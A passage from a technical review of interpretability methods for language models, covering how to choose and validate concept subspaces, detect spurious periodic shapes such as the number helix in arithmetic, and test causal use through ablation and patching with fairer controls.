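A simpler rule is to keep enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance. Tang and colleagues set this share at 98%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 95% in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* to compare the layers of Llama 3.1 70B as it matched words to definitions. The number of directions needed rose sharply in the middle layers. But they used a permutation test to choose the size of a subspace shared across layers.

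Keeping enough directions to reach a fixed share of the total variance doesn't account for how much of that variance is noise. Suppose a digit has two real directions with a variance of 2 each, and sampling noise adds 0.41 to each of the nine directions. The two real directions then account for 63% of the total, and reaching 95% takes all nine. If the real directions had variances of 100 and 1 instead, the first alone would account for more than 95% of the total, and the rule would drop the second even though its variance is well above the noise.

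Tang and colleagues checked their choice of dimension by varying the number of examples used to estimate the subspace and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The dimension stayed between 60 and 70. This supports their choice of dimension but doesn't show that the subspace itself stayed the same, because two 65-dimensional subspaces can span different directions.

Another common method is to plot performance against the number of directions and stop where the curve flattens. *Beyond Language* (2026) chose ten directions this way for a PCA of concept centroids. The method is reasonable when the curve has a clear bend, but many curves don't have one.

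### Held-out accuracy

Accuracy on problems not used for fitting is closer to what most experimenters care about. A standard rule is to find the number of directions with the best accuracy, then choose the smallest number whose accuracy is within one standard error of that best. Kumar and colleagues apply a one-standard-error rule, with five-fold cross-validation, to the LDA directions inside their subspace, but they use it only as a diagnostic and don't change the subspace based on the result.

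The held-out problems must not be used to compute the centroids. Suppose there are ten random labels with 1,000 activations each and, again, 4,096 coordinates of variance 1. If the nine directions are computed from all 10,000 activations before the split into training and test sets, a classifier will get roughly two thirds of the test labels right, when it should get 10%. This happens because each test activation has shifted its group's centroid slightly towards itself, and these small shifts add up over 4,096 coordinates. Recomputing the directions from each training set alone prevents this.

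Shrinking the subspace can also improve one measure while worsening another. In the speech experiment, keeping 16 directions instead of the full vectors lowered accuracy from 11.69% to 9.49% but raised the average cosine between recordings of the same style in different sentences from 0.152 to 0.285. An experimenter who wants to recognise styles would therefore keep more directions than one who wants a consistent direction for each style.

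### Agreement between halves of the data

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a reproducible direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested this with 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, covering 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer. They repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, computed the difference between the average pleased and annoyed activations in each group, and measured the cosine between the two resulting directions.

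| Language | Agreement between halves, four models |
|---|---|
| English | 0.737 to 0.870 |
| Hausa | 0.589 to 0.762 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 to 0.399 |

Classifiers predicted the sentiment better than chance in every language. With the smallest Gemma 4 model on Yoruba, the classifier was right 62.5% of the time, although the directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.101.

Agreement between halves understates how accurate the full estimate is, because the full estimate uses twice as much data. Said and colleagues use a standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), to convert an agreement of r between halves into the expected agreement between two samples of the full size. If the errors are independent, the square root of the corrected value is the cosine between the full estimate and the true direction. An agreement of 0.101 gives a cosine of about 0.43, or an angle of 65°, and an agreement of 0.870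 gives 0.96, or 15°.

To choose a rank, the experimenter can compute a subspace from each half of the data and add directions one at a time until the largest principal angle between the two subspaces becomes too large. Related examples should stay in the same half, as Said and colleagues did with topics. For addition problems, this could mean keeping 23 + 17 and 17 + 23 together.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026) instead draws random samples with replacement from the data, and defines the stability score as 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles between each sample's subspace and a reference. If the reference comes from the same data, the subspaces share much of their noise. With random labels and equal noise in every direction, the angles would typically be around 45° and the score about 0.3. The cosine between separate halves of the data would be close to zero, which makes noise easier to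 recognise.

A stable direction can still represent something other than the intended concept. In one model, Said and colleagues found a Yoruba direction with an agreement of 0.943, but its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. They excluded the result because this cosine exceeded the limit of 0.15 they had set beforehand.

### Weighting directions instead of dropping them

Every rule so far keeps a direction completely or drops it completely. A conceptor gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1. Jaeger introduced conceptors for recurrent networks, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes their use in language models as a "soft projection". If R is the average of xxᵀ over the activations x, the conceptor is

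K = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

It has the same eigenvectors as R, and a direction with eigenvalue λ gets the weight

λ / (λ + α⁻²).

The parameter α, called the aperture, sets the eigenvalue at which a direction's weight is one half. With α = 10, that eigenvalue is 0.01. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.09 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.001 gets a weight of 0.09.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) averages these weights over all dimensions to get a measure called the quota. The paper compares how well the quota and the share of variance in the first ten components predict the layers at which a classifier can best read sentiment, political leaning or depression. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the share of variance had a correlation of at most 0.30 with the classifier's performance on any test set, while the quota had a correlation of 0.84 to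 0.96 on five of the six. On the sixth, where the classifier did little better than chance at any layer, the quota also failed to predict performance. In Gemma 2 2B, the two measures predicted performance about equally well.

So a cutoff after ten components can discard information in medium-sized directions. But the quota measures how widely the activations vary, not whether that variation follows the concept, so it is better suited to choosing a layer than choosing directions.

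An experimenter could apply the same weights to the between-value covariance, which does follow the concept. In the example with two real directions and seven noise directions, the estimated variances are about 2.41 and 0.41. Setting α⁻² to 0.41 gives each real direction a weight of 0.85, but each noise direction still gets 0.5. The seven noise weights total 3.5, more than the 1.7 for the two real directions. Subtracting the average noise before computing the weights would help.

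Soft weights also make interventions harder to interpret. Projecting onto a subspace twice is the same as projecting once, but applying a conceptor twice turns a weight of 0.5 into 0.25. Soft weights seem most useful when the singular values decline gradually and any cutoff would be arbitrary.

### How far the estimate can be from the true subspace

Davis and Kahan proved in 1970 that a small error in a symmetric matrix can't rotate its leading subspace much if the eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff are far apart. Let S_b be the true between-value covariance, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and Ŝ_b the estimate. If θ is the largest principal angle between their leading r-dimensional subspaces, then

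sin θ ≤ 2‖Ŝ_b − S_b‖ / (λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁),

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the bound in this form. It goes back to Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. The usual statement of the theorem measures the gap between a mixture of true and estimated eigenvalues, while Yu and colleagues use only the true ones.

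The bound's denominator is the gap between the last variance kept and the first one dropped, so the bound depends on where the cutoff falls. In the earlier near-tie, the variances are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.5, and the error is 0.01. Keeping one direction gives a bound of 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2, which is no help because a sine can't exceed 1. Keeping two gives 2 × 0.01/0.49 ≈ 0.04, so the estimated plane is at most about 2.3° from the true one.

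If the experimenter keeps every real direction, the next true eigenvalue is zero, so the gap equals the variance of the weakest one. Adding a weak direction can therefore make the whole subspace look less reliable, even if the stronger directions are accurate.

More data reduces the numerator. For the earlier example with two digits, centroids 4 apart and noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the gap is 4 and the angles are:

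| Examples per digit | Typical angle | Davis–Kahan bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36° | none |
| 10,000 | 13° | 30° |
| 100,000 | 4° | 8.5° |

Once the error is small, using ten times as many examples reduces both the angle and the bound by a factor of about √10 ≈ 3.2. Even with 100,000 examples, the bound is about twice the typical angle. Two-digit addition has only 1,000 problems per answer digit, so in this example the theorem guarantees nothing about the real dataset.

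In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that they can recover concept directions in models that control robots. Assuming bounded noise and a clear gap, they derive an error of order √(log d / n) for n examples and d coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 examples, that expression is 0.09, but it leaves out a constant that depends on the size of the noise. If every coordinate has noise of variance 1, the noise vector typically has length √d = 64, so the actual error can be far larger than 0.09.

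In practice, the true eigenvalues and the true error are unknown, so the bound is more useful for deciding where to cut than for estimating the angle. Comparing the halves estimates that angle directly. If nine directions pass the permutation test but the halves agree on only the first four, and there is a wide gap after the fourth singular value, four is the safer choice for studying how the digits are arranged. Removing the digit still requires all nine, because the removal must leave no difference between the centroids.

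## Reading the arrangement of values inside the subspace

Each value v of the concept has a position Bᵀ(μᵥ − μ) in the subspace, where B is a basis for the subspace and each basis direction gives one coordinate. The ten digits, for example, become ten points, which may form a line or a circle. The shape can suggest how the model calculates. If the digits lie around a circle, the model could add by rotating, with 9 leading back to 0.

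A common way to look for such figures is Fourier analysis, which writes the positions as a sum of waves. Any ten points are exactly a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. The first four periods take two directions each (a cosine and a sine) and the last takes one, which makes nine, the maximum for a digit. Finding waves in a digit's centroids therefore means little, and the informative measure is the share of the variance at each period. Ten unrelated centroids have on average 22% of their variance at period 10 (two directions out of nine), while ten points evenly spaced around a circle have all of it there.

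### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the activations near the start of the model. There were clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component was also close to a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

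a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring, so they call this figure a generalised helix. To fit it, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and ran a linear regression. One of the nine functions, the sine with period 2, is zero for every whole number, so the fit has at most eight useful dimensions.

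The same functions of a + b also describe the final token, where the answer forms. At some layers of GPT-J, this fit preserved the model's answer better than 27 principal components did. The fit was weaker in Llama, which may also use other methods.

The peak at period 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. This is probably because a Fourier transform of n numbers only tests waves that complete a whole number of cycles over those n numbers. A wave of period 2 completes 180 cycles in 360 numbers but 180.5 in 361, so its peak spreads over neighbouring frequencies. It's therefore best to choose a range whose length is a multiple of each period of interest.

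### Six dimensions for adding a constant

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin et al., 2025) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five solved examples in which the second number was always k more than the first, followed by a new first number. Across prompts, k ranged from 1 to 30, and the model had to infer it from the examples.

They looked for k in the outputs of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. They used an optimisation procedure to pick out 33 heads, and replacing the outputs of 30 of these with their averages over all k did little harm. Using PCA on each of the remaining three, they found that six of the 128 dimensions accounted for the head's effect. Four of the six followed the units digit of k through sines and cosines, and two followed the overall size of k. Four dimensions are enough for two of the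 digit's five waves. Since k runs up to 30, the units digit goes through three cycles, which makes it possible to check whether the pattern repeats.

### Digits that split by carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 longer sums, each adding three 10-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, and they recorded the last layer's activation at the fifth digit. They plotted the activations with UMAP, a non-linear method that keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances.

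The activations formed ten clusters, one for each possible answer digit. Each cluster split into three strands, one for each incoming carry (0, 1 or 2). The strands connected across clusters according to the raw sum, the sum of the column's digits before the carry is added. For example, when the raw sum ends in 1, the answer digit is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the carry, and the three corresponding strands formed a path through those clusters. The activations for most wrong answers lay between clusters.

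Position along a path corresponded to the carry before rounding down. For example, if the two columns to the right have raw sums of 14 and 11, the unrounded carry is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the actual carry is 1.

Ten clusters are unsurprising at the last layer, where the model is about to write the digit. The paths follow partly from the labels, because any two of the raw sum's last digit, the carry and the answer digit determine the third. The unrounded carry and the location of the errors are better evidence that the paths are continuous. In the centroid method, grouping by answer digit alone averages the three strands and hides the carry.

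Averaging can also hide a shape completely. In the 2026 study of three-digit addition, Yan found that the directions for the sum of the units digits changed with the tens digits. A rotation within a shared low-rank subspace aligned the directions for different tens digits almost exactly. If a circle of digits turned by 36° with each step in the tens digit, the ten rotated copies would average to a single point, and centroids pooled over all problems would show no circle. Plotting the centroids separately for each tens digit would reveal it.

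### Months added in base 10

A shape found at one token may also play no direct part in a calculation at another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At the token for the month, the twelve months lie in a circle. At the final token, the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably only around layers 22 to 25. This suggests that the model doesn't find the answer by rotating around the circle of months.

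At layer 18 the model seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum, which later layers convert to February. Feucht and colleagues trained linear formulas on plain addition problems to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period from 1 to 150. The formulas reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the same formulas showed circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Moving activations between the tasks also supported this account. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward neurons, did the addition in all the tasks.

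The answer month fits the question as a label, but it doesn't match what the model stores at layer 18. Grouping that layer's activations by answer month would have averaged together the activations for sums of 2, 14 and 26, which all lead to February.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce waves that aren't in the data. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) demonstrates this, and *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses the demonstration. If signals merely vary smoothly over time or space, their principal components look like oscillations. Activations that vary smoothly with a number have the same problem.

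For example, suppose that each of the 4,096 coordinates takes an independent random step up or down from one digit to the next. Neighbouring digits then have similar centroids, but nothing repeats. Up to scale, the position of digit v along the j-th principal component is very close to

cos(πj(v + ½)/10)

and the variance along it is proportional to 1/sin²(πj/20). The first component has 62% of the variance and the second has 16%. The positions along them are:

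| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −0.89 | −0.99 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The second row is a wave with a period of exactly 10. Plotting it against the first row gives a horseshoe, which is easy to mistake for a circle with a gap. Fourier analysis can be just as misleading, since 63% of the variance in this example is at period 10.

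The artefact depends on the range of values. With a random walk over the numbers 0 to 99, 61% of the variance is at period 100 and 0.6% is at period 10. Smoothness therefore doesn't easily explain the number helix's periods of 2, 5 and 10, but it might explain the period of 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark are cautious about long periods, and chose 100 partly because our number system is base 10. Over a single cycle, a sine is also hard to tell from a straight line (the correlation is −0.78).

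Similarly, the two dimensions for the size of k could be a smooth curve and its bend.

### Telling a real period from smoothness

The simplest check is to compare distances using all the directions. On a true circle, 9 is as close to 0 as 1 is, but in the random walk, the squared distance from 0 to 9 is nine times that from 0 to 1.

It also helps to use a label that covers several cycles. If the experimenter groups by the whole operand instead of its last digit, a real period of 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same place in the plane of the circle. Changing the range is also useful because a wave that comes from smoothness stretches or shrinks with the range, while a real period of 10 stays at 10.

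Shuffling the order of the values can't distinguish a periodic arrangement from one that is only smooth, because it destroys both smoothness and repetition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix fitted to shuffled numbers no longer affected the model's answer. This shows that nine functions can't fit every arrangement, but a smooth curve without any period would also pass the test. Simulated random walks are a better comparison. Kantamneni and Tegmark's polynomial fit is also a good control, because polynomials follow smooth curves well. It had as many terms as the helix but did much worse at restoring the model's answer.

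The strength of a test on held-out values depends on which values are held out. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a curve with period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, …, 93 fell. Each landed roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. This supports a smooth curve but isn't evidence for a period of 10. In another test, they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used the remaining 20% for their interventions, and the helix still beat principal components. This is stronger evidence, although a smooth curve can also predict 23 from 22 and 24.

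A stricter test would leave out a whole block, such as 40 to 49, and check whether the fit predicts how these numbers differ from one another. A real period of 10 would make this predictable from the other decades, whereas smoothness alone would only place the numbers somewhere between 39 and 50.

### Comparing curves by marginal likelihood

Kumar and colleagues compare seven candidate shapes instead of judging plots by eye. Each shape is a list of functions of the value v, and the model of the data is

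position = weighted sum of the functions + noise

The weights can rotate, stretch or flatten the shape. Below, s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω = 2π/T for a period T. The last column counts the cases in which each shape came first:

| Shape | Functions, besides a constant | Highest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 13 |
| Line | s | 0 |
| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv | 4 |
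| Open helix | cos ωv, sin ωv, s | 2 |
| Torus | sines and cosines of two periods | 230 |
| Concentric | a circle with a slight, fixed change in radius | 0 |
| Ribbon | cos ωv, sin ωv, s, s cos ωv, s sin ωv | 1,208 |

A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. A torus is the surface of a ring, and the curve on it combines two circular motions.

A shape with more functions will nearly always fit better, so a comparison of errors would favour the ribbon. Kumar and colleagues use the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights a shape could have. If Φ is the matrix of the functions' values, with one row per activation, D the diagonal matrix of noise variances and α the prior variance of the weights, then for one coordinate z of the data

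log Z = −½ zᵀG⁻¹z − ½ log det G + constant, with G = αΦΦᵀ + D.

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises flexibility because each extra function makes the determinant of G larger. The evidence gap g is log Z for the best named shape minus log Z for the cubic. Kumar and colleagues select the named shape if g is at least 5, meaning the data are about 150 times as probable under that shape as under the cubic. They require a gap of at least 10 for concepts with six or fewer values.

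The ribbon had the highest evidence in 1,208 of 1,457 cases (83%) and the torus in 230 (16%). The cases pool three versions of the activations (unaltered, with the answer token's direction removed, and rescaled to length 1), so they aren't independent. In the 338 cases that met stricter conditions on stability, held-out error and the lead over the second-best shape, the best shape was always a ribbon or torus.

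The ribbon's better fit than the open helix isn't evidence against the number helix. The open helix tested here has one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has four and wasn't among the candidates. If theirs is the true shape, the ribbon might fit better only because it has more functions to approximate that shape. Likewise, a torus with periods 10 and 5 is the first two of a digit's five waves, which would also fit the four dimensions that Hu and colleagues found for the units digit.

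The cubic baseline may not guard well enough against smooth data. A ribbon whose period is long compared with the range of values can bend in almost the same ways as a fifth-degree polynomial. For a long random walk, a fifth-degree polynomial captures 87% of the variance on average, compared with 81% for a cubic. With thousands of activations, that difference can easily amount to more than 5 nats, the units of g. The search for periods doesn't prevent this, because the strongest wave in smooth data is usually one cycle over the whole range, and the method then tries periods of half, one, two and three times that length.

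So some of the ribbons could be smooth curves that don't repeat. Their fitted periods would help to show which ones do. Over the operands 0 to 99, a ribbon with a period of 10 would really repeat, but one with a period of 100 or 200 need not. Cross-validation doesn't settle whether a ribbon repeats, because it holds out individual problems and leaves others with the same value in the training data. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that they estimated the subspace, the periods and the noise from all the problems, so cross-validation tests only the weights.

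### Does the shape belong to the concept?

A real shape may still belong to a related variable, since most concepts' subspaces overlap. Kumar and colleagues test for this by removing the related variables and fitting the shape again. Before running any experiments, they listed the related variables for 46 of their 108 concepts. Let the columns of R be an orthonormal basis for the combined subspaces of those variables. The new positions are

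Bᵀ(I − RRᵀ)(x − μ)

They refit only the weights, keeping the periods and noise from the first fit, and compute a new evidence gap g′. If g′ is larger than g, they say that the concept owns the shape, and otherwise that it inherits the shape from a related variable.

The units digit of a product has to fail this test. An answer digit of 1 can only come from a partial product of 1, 21 or 81. If every pair of units digits is equally common, then

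μ(digit 1) = ¼ μ(1) + ½ μ(21) + ¼ μ(81)

because one pair of digits gives 1, two give 21 and one gives 81. Every answer digit's centroid is a weighted mean of this kind, so the answer digit's subspace lies inside the partial product's. Removing the partial product's subspace then leaves zero for every position, with nothing for a ribbon to fit. As expected, the answer digit inherited its shape in all 30 of the cases tested.

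This would happen no matter how the model stored the digit, so the result is not evidence of how the model does so. The same is true of regressing out the partial product.

Over all concepts, the test found 253 owned shapes in 1,330 cases (19%):

| Kind of concept | Cases | Owned |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of both operands, such as the larger one | 252 | 108 (43%) |
| Running sums (a column plus its incoming carry) | 180 | 49 (27%) |
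| Column sums | 151 | 30 (20%) |
| Operands | 124 | 25 (20%) |
| Operand digits | 298 | 33 (11%) |
| Partial products | 98 | 5 (5%) |
| Sum of the two numbers | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Answer digits | 129 | 0 |
| Carries | 88 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues observe that the quantities entering a column of the written calculation can have their own shapes, while the digits and carries leaving it never do. But many of those 217 failures were inevitable. The units carry is a function of the units column sum, which is on the carry's list, and the hundreds digit of the answer is the same variable as the tens carry, which is on that digit's list. The lists also range from one variable for an operand digit to nine for the tens digit of a product, and removing more subspaces leaves less to fit.

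The rule classifies 33 operand digits as owned, which is a reason to be cautious about it. The only variable on an operand digit's list is the operand, which determines the digit, so these concepts should fail for the same reason as the answer digit. They probably pass because the operand's estimated subspace is incomplete. The permutation test may drop its weaker directions, and in multiplication many large operands have too few problems to be included. What remains of the digit after the removal can then produce a larger evidence gap by chance.

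### The tens column sum in GPT-J

The tens column sum in addition is the sum of the two tens digits, so neither digit determines it alone. It is 3 for 23 + 17 and can take any value from 0 to 18. In GPT-J at layer 20, its shape was a ribbon with an evidence gap of 29,580. Removing the subspaces of the two tens digits eliminated 70% of the variance, but the gap rose to 55,758, so the ribbon did not depend on those subspaces. This was one of only 46 cases that passed this test, met the strictest standard for the shape, and affected the model's output.

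If GPT-J stored only the two tens digits, each in its own directions, the column sum's centroids would lie inside the digits' subspaces, and removing those subspaces would leave almost nothing of the centroids. So the result is good evidence that the activations contain something that depends on the two digits jointly.

However, that something may not be the column sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix in the total a + b fits GPT-J's activations at the same token, and one of its circles has a period of 100. Raising the tens column sum by 1 raises the total by 10, which is a tenth of a turn. The curve therefore winds nearly twice as the column sum goes from 0 to 18, which matches the two turns in Kumar and colleagues' plot. Removing the tens digits wouldn't remove this circle, because for any fixed tens digit, the circle averages out over the ten values of the other. The total isn't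 on the column sum's list, so the shape attributed to the column sum could come from the total.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a shape can wrongly look owned if a variable is missing from the list, or inherited if a removal deletes the concept's own directions. They describe ownership as relative to the list and consider their count of cases that pass every test to be conservative.

The rule is also biased towards "inherited". It tests whether the evidence gap grew, but how much of the shape remains is usually more relevant. If a removal halves every coordinate but leaves the shape intact, the gap falls by roughly three quarters and the rule counts the shape as inherited, even if the remaining gap is thousands of nats. Conversely, the gap can grow because the removed part was a smooth trend that the cubic fitted well. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, since only four of the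 1,330 results were within 5 nats of changing.

Adding the total to the list wouldn't settle whether the model stores the column sum, because the total nearly determines that sum. A better test would compare problems with the same total but different column sums, such as 20 + 30 and 25 + 25, whose tens column sums are 5 and 4. The two problems should fall at the same point on the curve if the model stores the total, and a tenth of a turn apart if it stores the column sum.

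A similar test can work for the answer digit. The experimenter leaves out all problems whose partial product is 21 when estimating the digit's directions, then projects the omitted problems onto those directions. If the directions represent the last digit, the omitted problems should land near those with partial products of 1 and 81. If the directions represent the size of the partial product, the omitted problems should land near those with 20 and 24.

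## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

Every step so far only observes activations. A subspace can encode the answer digit without affecting the model's answer, so an experimenter also has to change the activations' components in the subspace and measure how the model's output changes.

### Readable but unused

Later layers are affected by only some directions of an activation. If a layer multiplies the activation by a matrix, any direction that the matrix sends to zero has no effect on the result, however closely the activation along that direction varies with the answer digit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that a classifier can succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept, such as word frequency when the concept is part of speech.

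Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied two-layer transformers that complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to know which bracket opened last. A linear probe could predict the number of open brackets fairly well from the activations, but removing the directions the probe relied on didn't lower accuracy at all on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. The model may still use the probe's directions, because other interventions suggested that they help it work out where to attend.

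*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that solves Sudokus and mazes. Many task variables were readable, but removing their directions had weak effects or effects like those of random controls. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where some middle-layer tokens influenced the model's count even though the count was hard to read from them.

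Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings shared only 22 members. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer in 13 to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

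The gap was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, when they ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. The comparison also favours the shared features, because these were chosen partly for their effect on the output. The result is still good evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

### Ablation and patching

Let h be the activation at the equals sign and h̄ its mean over all problems. In this section, the columns of P are an orthonormal basis of the subspace, so PPᵀ is the projection onto it. Ablation replaces the part of h inside the subspace by its average:

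h → h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

Patching replaces that part by the corresponding part of h′, the activation from another problem, called the donor:

h → h + PPᵀ(h′ − h)

Suppose a model arranges the last digits of products around a circle of radius 1, with digit v at an angle of 36v degrees. The activation for 23 × 17 = 391 then has coordinates (0.81, 0.59) in the plane of the circle. If every pair of units digits is equally common, the mean is at (0.10, 0) rather than at the centre, because far more products end in 0 than in 1. Ablation sets these coordinates to the mean for every problem, so the plane no longer contains any information about the last digit.

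Patching can use the donor problem 34 × 12 = 408, whose last digit, 8, is at (0.31, −0.95) in the plane. It moves the activation for 23 × 17 = 391 to that point and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. If the model uses the plane only for the last digit, it should now answer 398. An answer of 408 would mean that the plane contains more of the donor's answer than its last digit.

### Interventions on arithmetic

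Kumar and colleagues ran both interventions on the 1,330 cases with an ownership result (whether a fitted shape belongs to the concept or to a related variable). Ablating the whole concept subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the directions that the fitted shape occupies (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. That share was 69% in GPT-J, 60% in Pythia and 42% in Llama.

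For the core concepts, such as the two numbers, the carry and the answer digits, the accuracy changes from ablating the whole subspace were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 or 16 | Layer 20 or 24 | Layer 24 or 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, addition | −1.9 | −15.6 | −53.0 | −17.1 | −12.2 |
| GPT-J, multiplication | +0.1 | −8.5 | −14.6 | −5.9 | −8.6 |
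| Llama, addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | −28.3 | −6.4 | −15.3 |
| Llama, multiplication | 0.0 | −0.7 | −3.2 | −3.7 | −2.4 |
| Pythia, addition | −0.5 | −1.5 | −47.3 | −19.1 | −29.5 |
| Pythia, multiplication | −0.6 | −9.4 | −26.4 | −6.2 | −5.6 |

The effect is largest at the middle layer in five of the six rows. The exception is multiplication in Llama, where all the effects are small. Kumar and colleagues argue that directions that only prepare the output token would matter most at the deepest layers, so the subspaces probably do more than that.

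Subspaces can be readable but unused, as at layers 4 and 8 when Llama does addition. Every core concept passed the permutation test at those layers, but ablation changed accuracy by an average of 0.0 points. This fits the earlier finding that Llama's final token needs no information about the specific problem for the first 15 layers. Later layers can still get the information removed at layer 8 from the tokens for the two numbers.

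Kumar and colleagues also measured logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. For the core concepts, ablating the whole subspace lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.85 more than ablating random subspaces did, and patching raised the donor answer's logit by 1.70 more. For the shape's directions alone, the differences were 0.55 and 1.02. In the running example, the last digit of a product, ablating the shape's directions lowered the correct answer's logit more than ablating random subspaces did, by 0.78 in GPT-J, 0.40 in Llama and 0.82 in Pythia.

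The patching measure isn't well suited to testing a subspace for a single digit. It tracks the donor's full answer, 408, but a patch that changed only the last digit would favour 398. A rise for 408 therefore shows that the subspace affects the output, but not that it controls the last digit specifically. Recording the logits of both tokens would distinguish a change to the last digit from a broader effect on the answer.

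A shape counts as causally active if ablating its directions changes the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than ablating random subspaces does. A change of 0.5 changes the odds of the correct token against any other by a factor of about 1.65, if the other token's logit stays the same. By this standard, 41% of the owned shapes and 42% of the inherited ones were active. It isn't surprising that the inherited shapes were active about as often, because an inherited shape lies largely in directions that a related variable also uses, so ablating it damages that variable too.

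Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four criteria: a readable concept, a shape that met the strictest standard, ownership and causal activity. About 32% of the cases met the shape standard, 19% were owned and 42% were active. If these three properties were independent, about 33 cases would have all of them by coincidence, so 46 is only slightly more than that. The 46 also include repeats, because the same activations appear in three versions. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, and only five of those combinations passed in all three versions.

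One of the 46 is the tens column sum in GPT-J at layer 20. Ablating its whole subspace lowered accuracy by 56.6 points, and ablating the ribbon's directions lowered it by 35.5. Both effects are large, but they, like the ribbon's shape, could be due to the total of the two numbers rather than the tens column sum.

### Fairer controls

The logit figures are relative to five random subspaces of the same rank, but the accuracy figures are not corrected this way. The random subspaces are also a weak control. A random nine-dimensional subspace contains on average 9/4,096, or 0.2%, of the activations' variance, whereas the earlier comparison of distances suggested that a concept subspace may contain half or more. If it contains half, ablating it moves a typical activation about 15 times as far as ablating a random subspace. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their control matches the concept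 subspace's rank but not its variance.

A better control would contain as much variance as the concept subspace. The experimenter can build one by combining principal components at random and keeping only the combinations with about the same variance as the concept subspace. But if the concept subspace contains more than half of all the variance, no subspace perpendicular to it can contain as much. In that case, the experimenter can move the activation the same distance in a random direction, though this may produce an activation unlike any real one.

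Shuffled labels provide a control that takes less computation, because the permutation test already computes their centroids. The leading directions of these centroids tend towards those in which activations vary most. Ablating these leading directions would show how much damage comes from removing high-variance directions unrelated to the concept.

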